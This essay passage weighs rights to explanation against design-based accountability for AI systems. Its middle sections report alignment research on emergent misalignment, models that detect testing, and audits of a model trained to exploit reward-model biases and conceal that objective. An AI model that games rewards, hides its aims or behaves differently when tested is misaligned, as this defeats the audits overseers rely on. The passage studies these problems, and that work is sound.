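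In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) worries about people losing *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to leave. To protect it, Vredenburgh argues for a right to both causal and normative explanations of an institution's rules. In the terms used here, the normative explanation largely concerns design and justification, while the causal one requires some knowledge of how the system turns facts into outcomes. For example, an applicant who knows only that the bank wants to limit its losses can't tell what to do differently.

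*No right to an explanation* separates several versions of this right and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, it does not exist. Even so, Vredenburgh identifies something that a purely design-based account leaves out. The bank could supply much of it by testing its model, without understanding how the model works inside.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a problem that concerns large models in particular. Amodei observed that ordinary software does things because somebody programmed it to. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a person decided that it should. Developers of generative AI, by contrast, set the conditions for training, much as a gardener does for a plant, but do not choose the structure that grows. Amodei worries that models could develop a tendency to deceive people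 or seek power without anyone intending it. If so, even an honest and complete statement of the developer's intentions would describe the model poorly.

### Is design information always available?

Kroll wants explanations to address the decisions that people made during design, because such information is "always available". Kroll concedes later in the same paper that this information "generally is not available to the people who need it for review". The two statements are compatible if the first means that the information exists and the second means that its owners do not share it.

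That reading works for the bank's credit model because the bank chose what to predict, which inputs to use and where to set the cut-off, and someone there could be required to explain those choices. But for a general-purpose model, some of this information does not exist.

Kroll's argument starts from a judgement that a system is fit for some use, but a large language model has an open-ended purpose. Its developer may have judged it fit for conversation and programming without considering mortgages. If a bank then uses it for mortgages, the bank has to judge whether it is fit for that use, and the bank knows far less about the model than the developer does.

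Training also produces behaviour that designers never considered. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code became malicious. A full record of those experiments would list every line of insecure code and the reason for including it, but it would contain no decision to make the models malicious. This is a counterexample to Kroll's claim that designers consider the behaviours of any human artefact while they design and build it.

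Kroll wrote in 2018, mainly about systems that score and sort people, so it would be unfair to call this an oversight. But it means that asking the people who built a system can fail even when they are honest, well organised and willing to talk.

### Releasing a model is a decision too

A defender of Kroll can answer that the developer still decided to release the model, knowing that it couldn't predict what the model would do. The developer can therefore explain what it tested, what it found, which uses it ruled out, what it would do if something went wrong, and why it thought all this was enough. Kroll complains that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures", and a developer who says that models are grown rather than built comes close to doing that.

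The reply is right about responsibility. We hold doctors to a standard of care even though they can't foresee how every patient will respond, and the same standard could apply to companies that release models. The reply also answers the point about open purposes. A developer can say "we do not know whether this is safe for mortgage advice", and a bank that uses the model for that anyway has made its own decision.

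A decision to release a model is only as sound as the evidence about what the model does. A developer may sincerely explain, with good documentation, that it released a model because the model behaved well in testing. But if the model can tell when it is being tested, that behavior may be no evidence of how it will behave after release. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked inside the model to decide how far to trust its tests.

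The two kinds of explanation serve different purposes. The people who release a model owe everyone else a justification for its design and deployment, and for the most capable models, part of the evidence for that justification may have to come from examining how the model works inside.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much that kind of access helps an investigator. They gave a language model an objective that it would not disclose and asked teams of researchers to discover it.

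The objective was to win high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. For example, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The model went on to exploit some biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

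Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's parameters and training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers.

| Access | Result | Kinds of evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and conversation (three teams) | All three found the objective | Features from sparse autoencoders, searches of the training documents, and prompts designed to draw out the behaviour |
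| Conversation only (one team) | Did not find it | Prompts and answers |

Results from four teams are weak evidence that auditors need to look inside the system. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it being the team with the least access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the parameters from the value of the data, because the same three teams had both.

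The training data is part of a system's design record. Here it was unusually revealing because the experimenters had included documents that described the biases in plain English, and an auditor who found those documents had most of the answer. Someone investigating emergent misalignment would find only bad code in the training data. The experimenters could have explained everything in two sentences, so the exercise is best understood as a model of cases in which the developer doesn't know what training has produced, or won't say.

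Later results are more favourable to behavioural testing. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent. A single investigation found the objective about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the fact in most of their tests was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

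*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Its auditing agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases but less overall. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, so the original experiment may have been one of the easier cases.

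These results suggest that behavioural testing is the best place to start and will often be enough to show that something is wrong. Training data can be decisive if the cause is written in it. Access to the parameters mostly gives investigators ideas about what to test next, and matters most when the model has learned to hide the behaviour they are looking for. All these auditors were looking for a planted problem, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is a problem at all. These success rates also can't be used to judge how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

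### Who is reassured?

Suppose a developer supplied all the design records, test results and training data, along with a careful study of the model's internals. Powell (2021), in *Explanations as governance?*, warns that this could still make things worse. Powell worked with algorithm designers on who should have to explain what, and to whom. Powell's concern is that experts feel reassured when they can give or receive explanations, which makes it seem legitimate to rely on such systems even more, while nobody takes responsibility for understanding the social setting or deciding what is in the public interest.

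The warning fits internal explanations well. An engineer who has traced a loan refusal to a feature for missed payments has learned something real and may feel that the matter is under control. But this finding does not settle whether people who missed payments during an illness should be refused credit, and the engineer is not the right person to decide that.

Explaining design and deployment can also become a formality, although supporters often present it as the solution to that problem. A bank can fill in every section of an impact assessment, have a committee approve it and send it to a regulator that checks only that no section is blank. The bank, the committee and the regulator can then all point to the document. If the assessment says that the system serves "customers' interests", somebody still has to ask the customers whether it does.

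Pamuk's account suggests that a justification matters when the people who receive it can question it, reject it and impose consequences on those who gave it. England's exam formula met that condition in August 2020, when pupils and parents understood enough of it to object and the government gave way.
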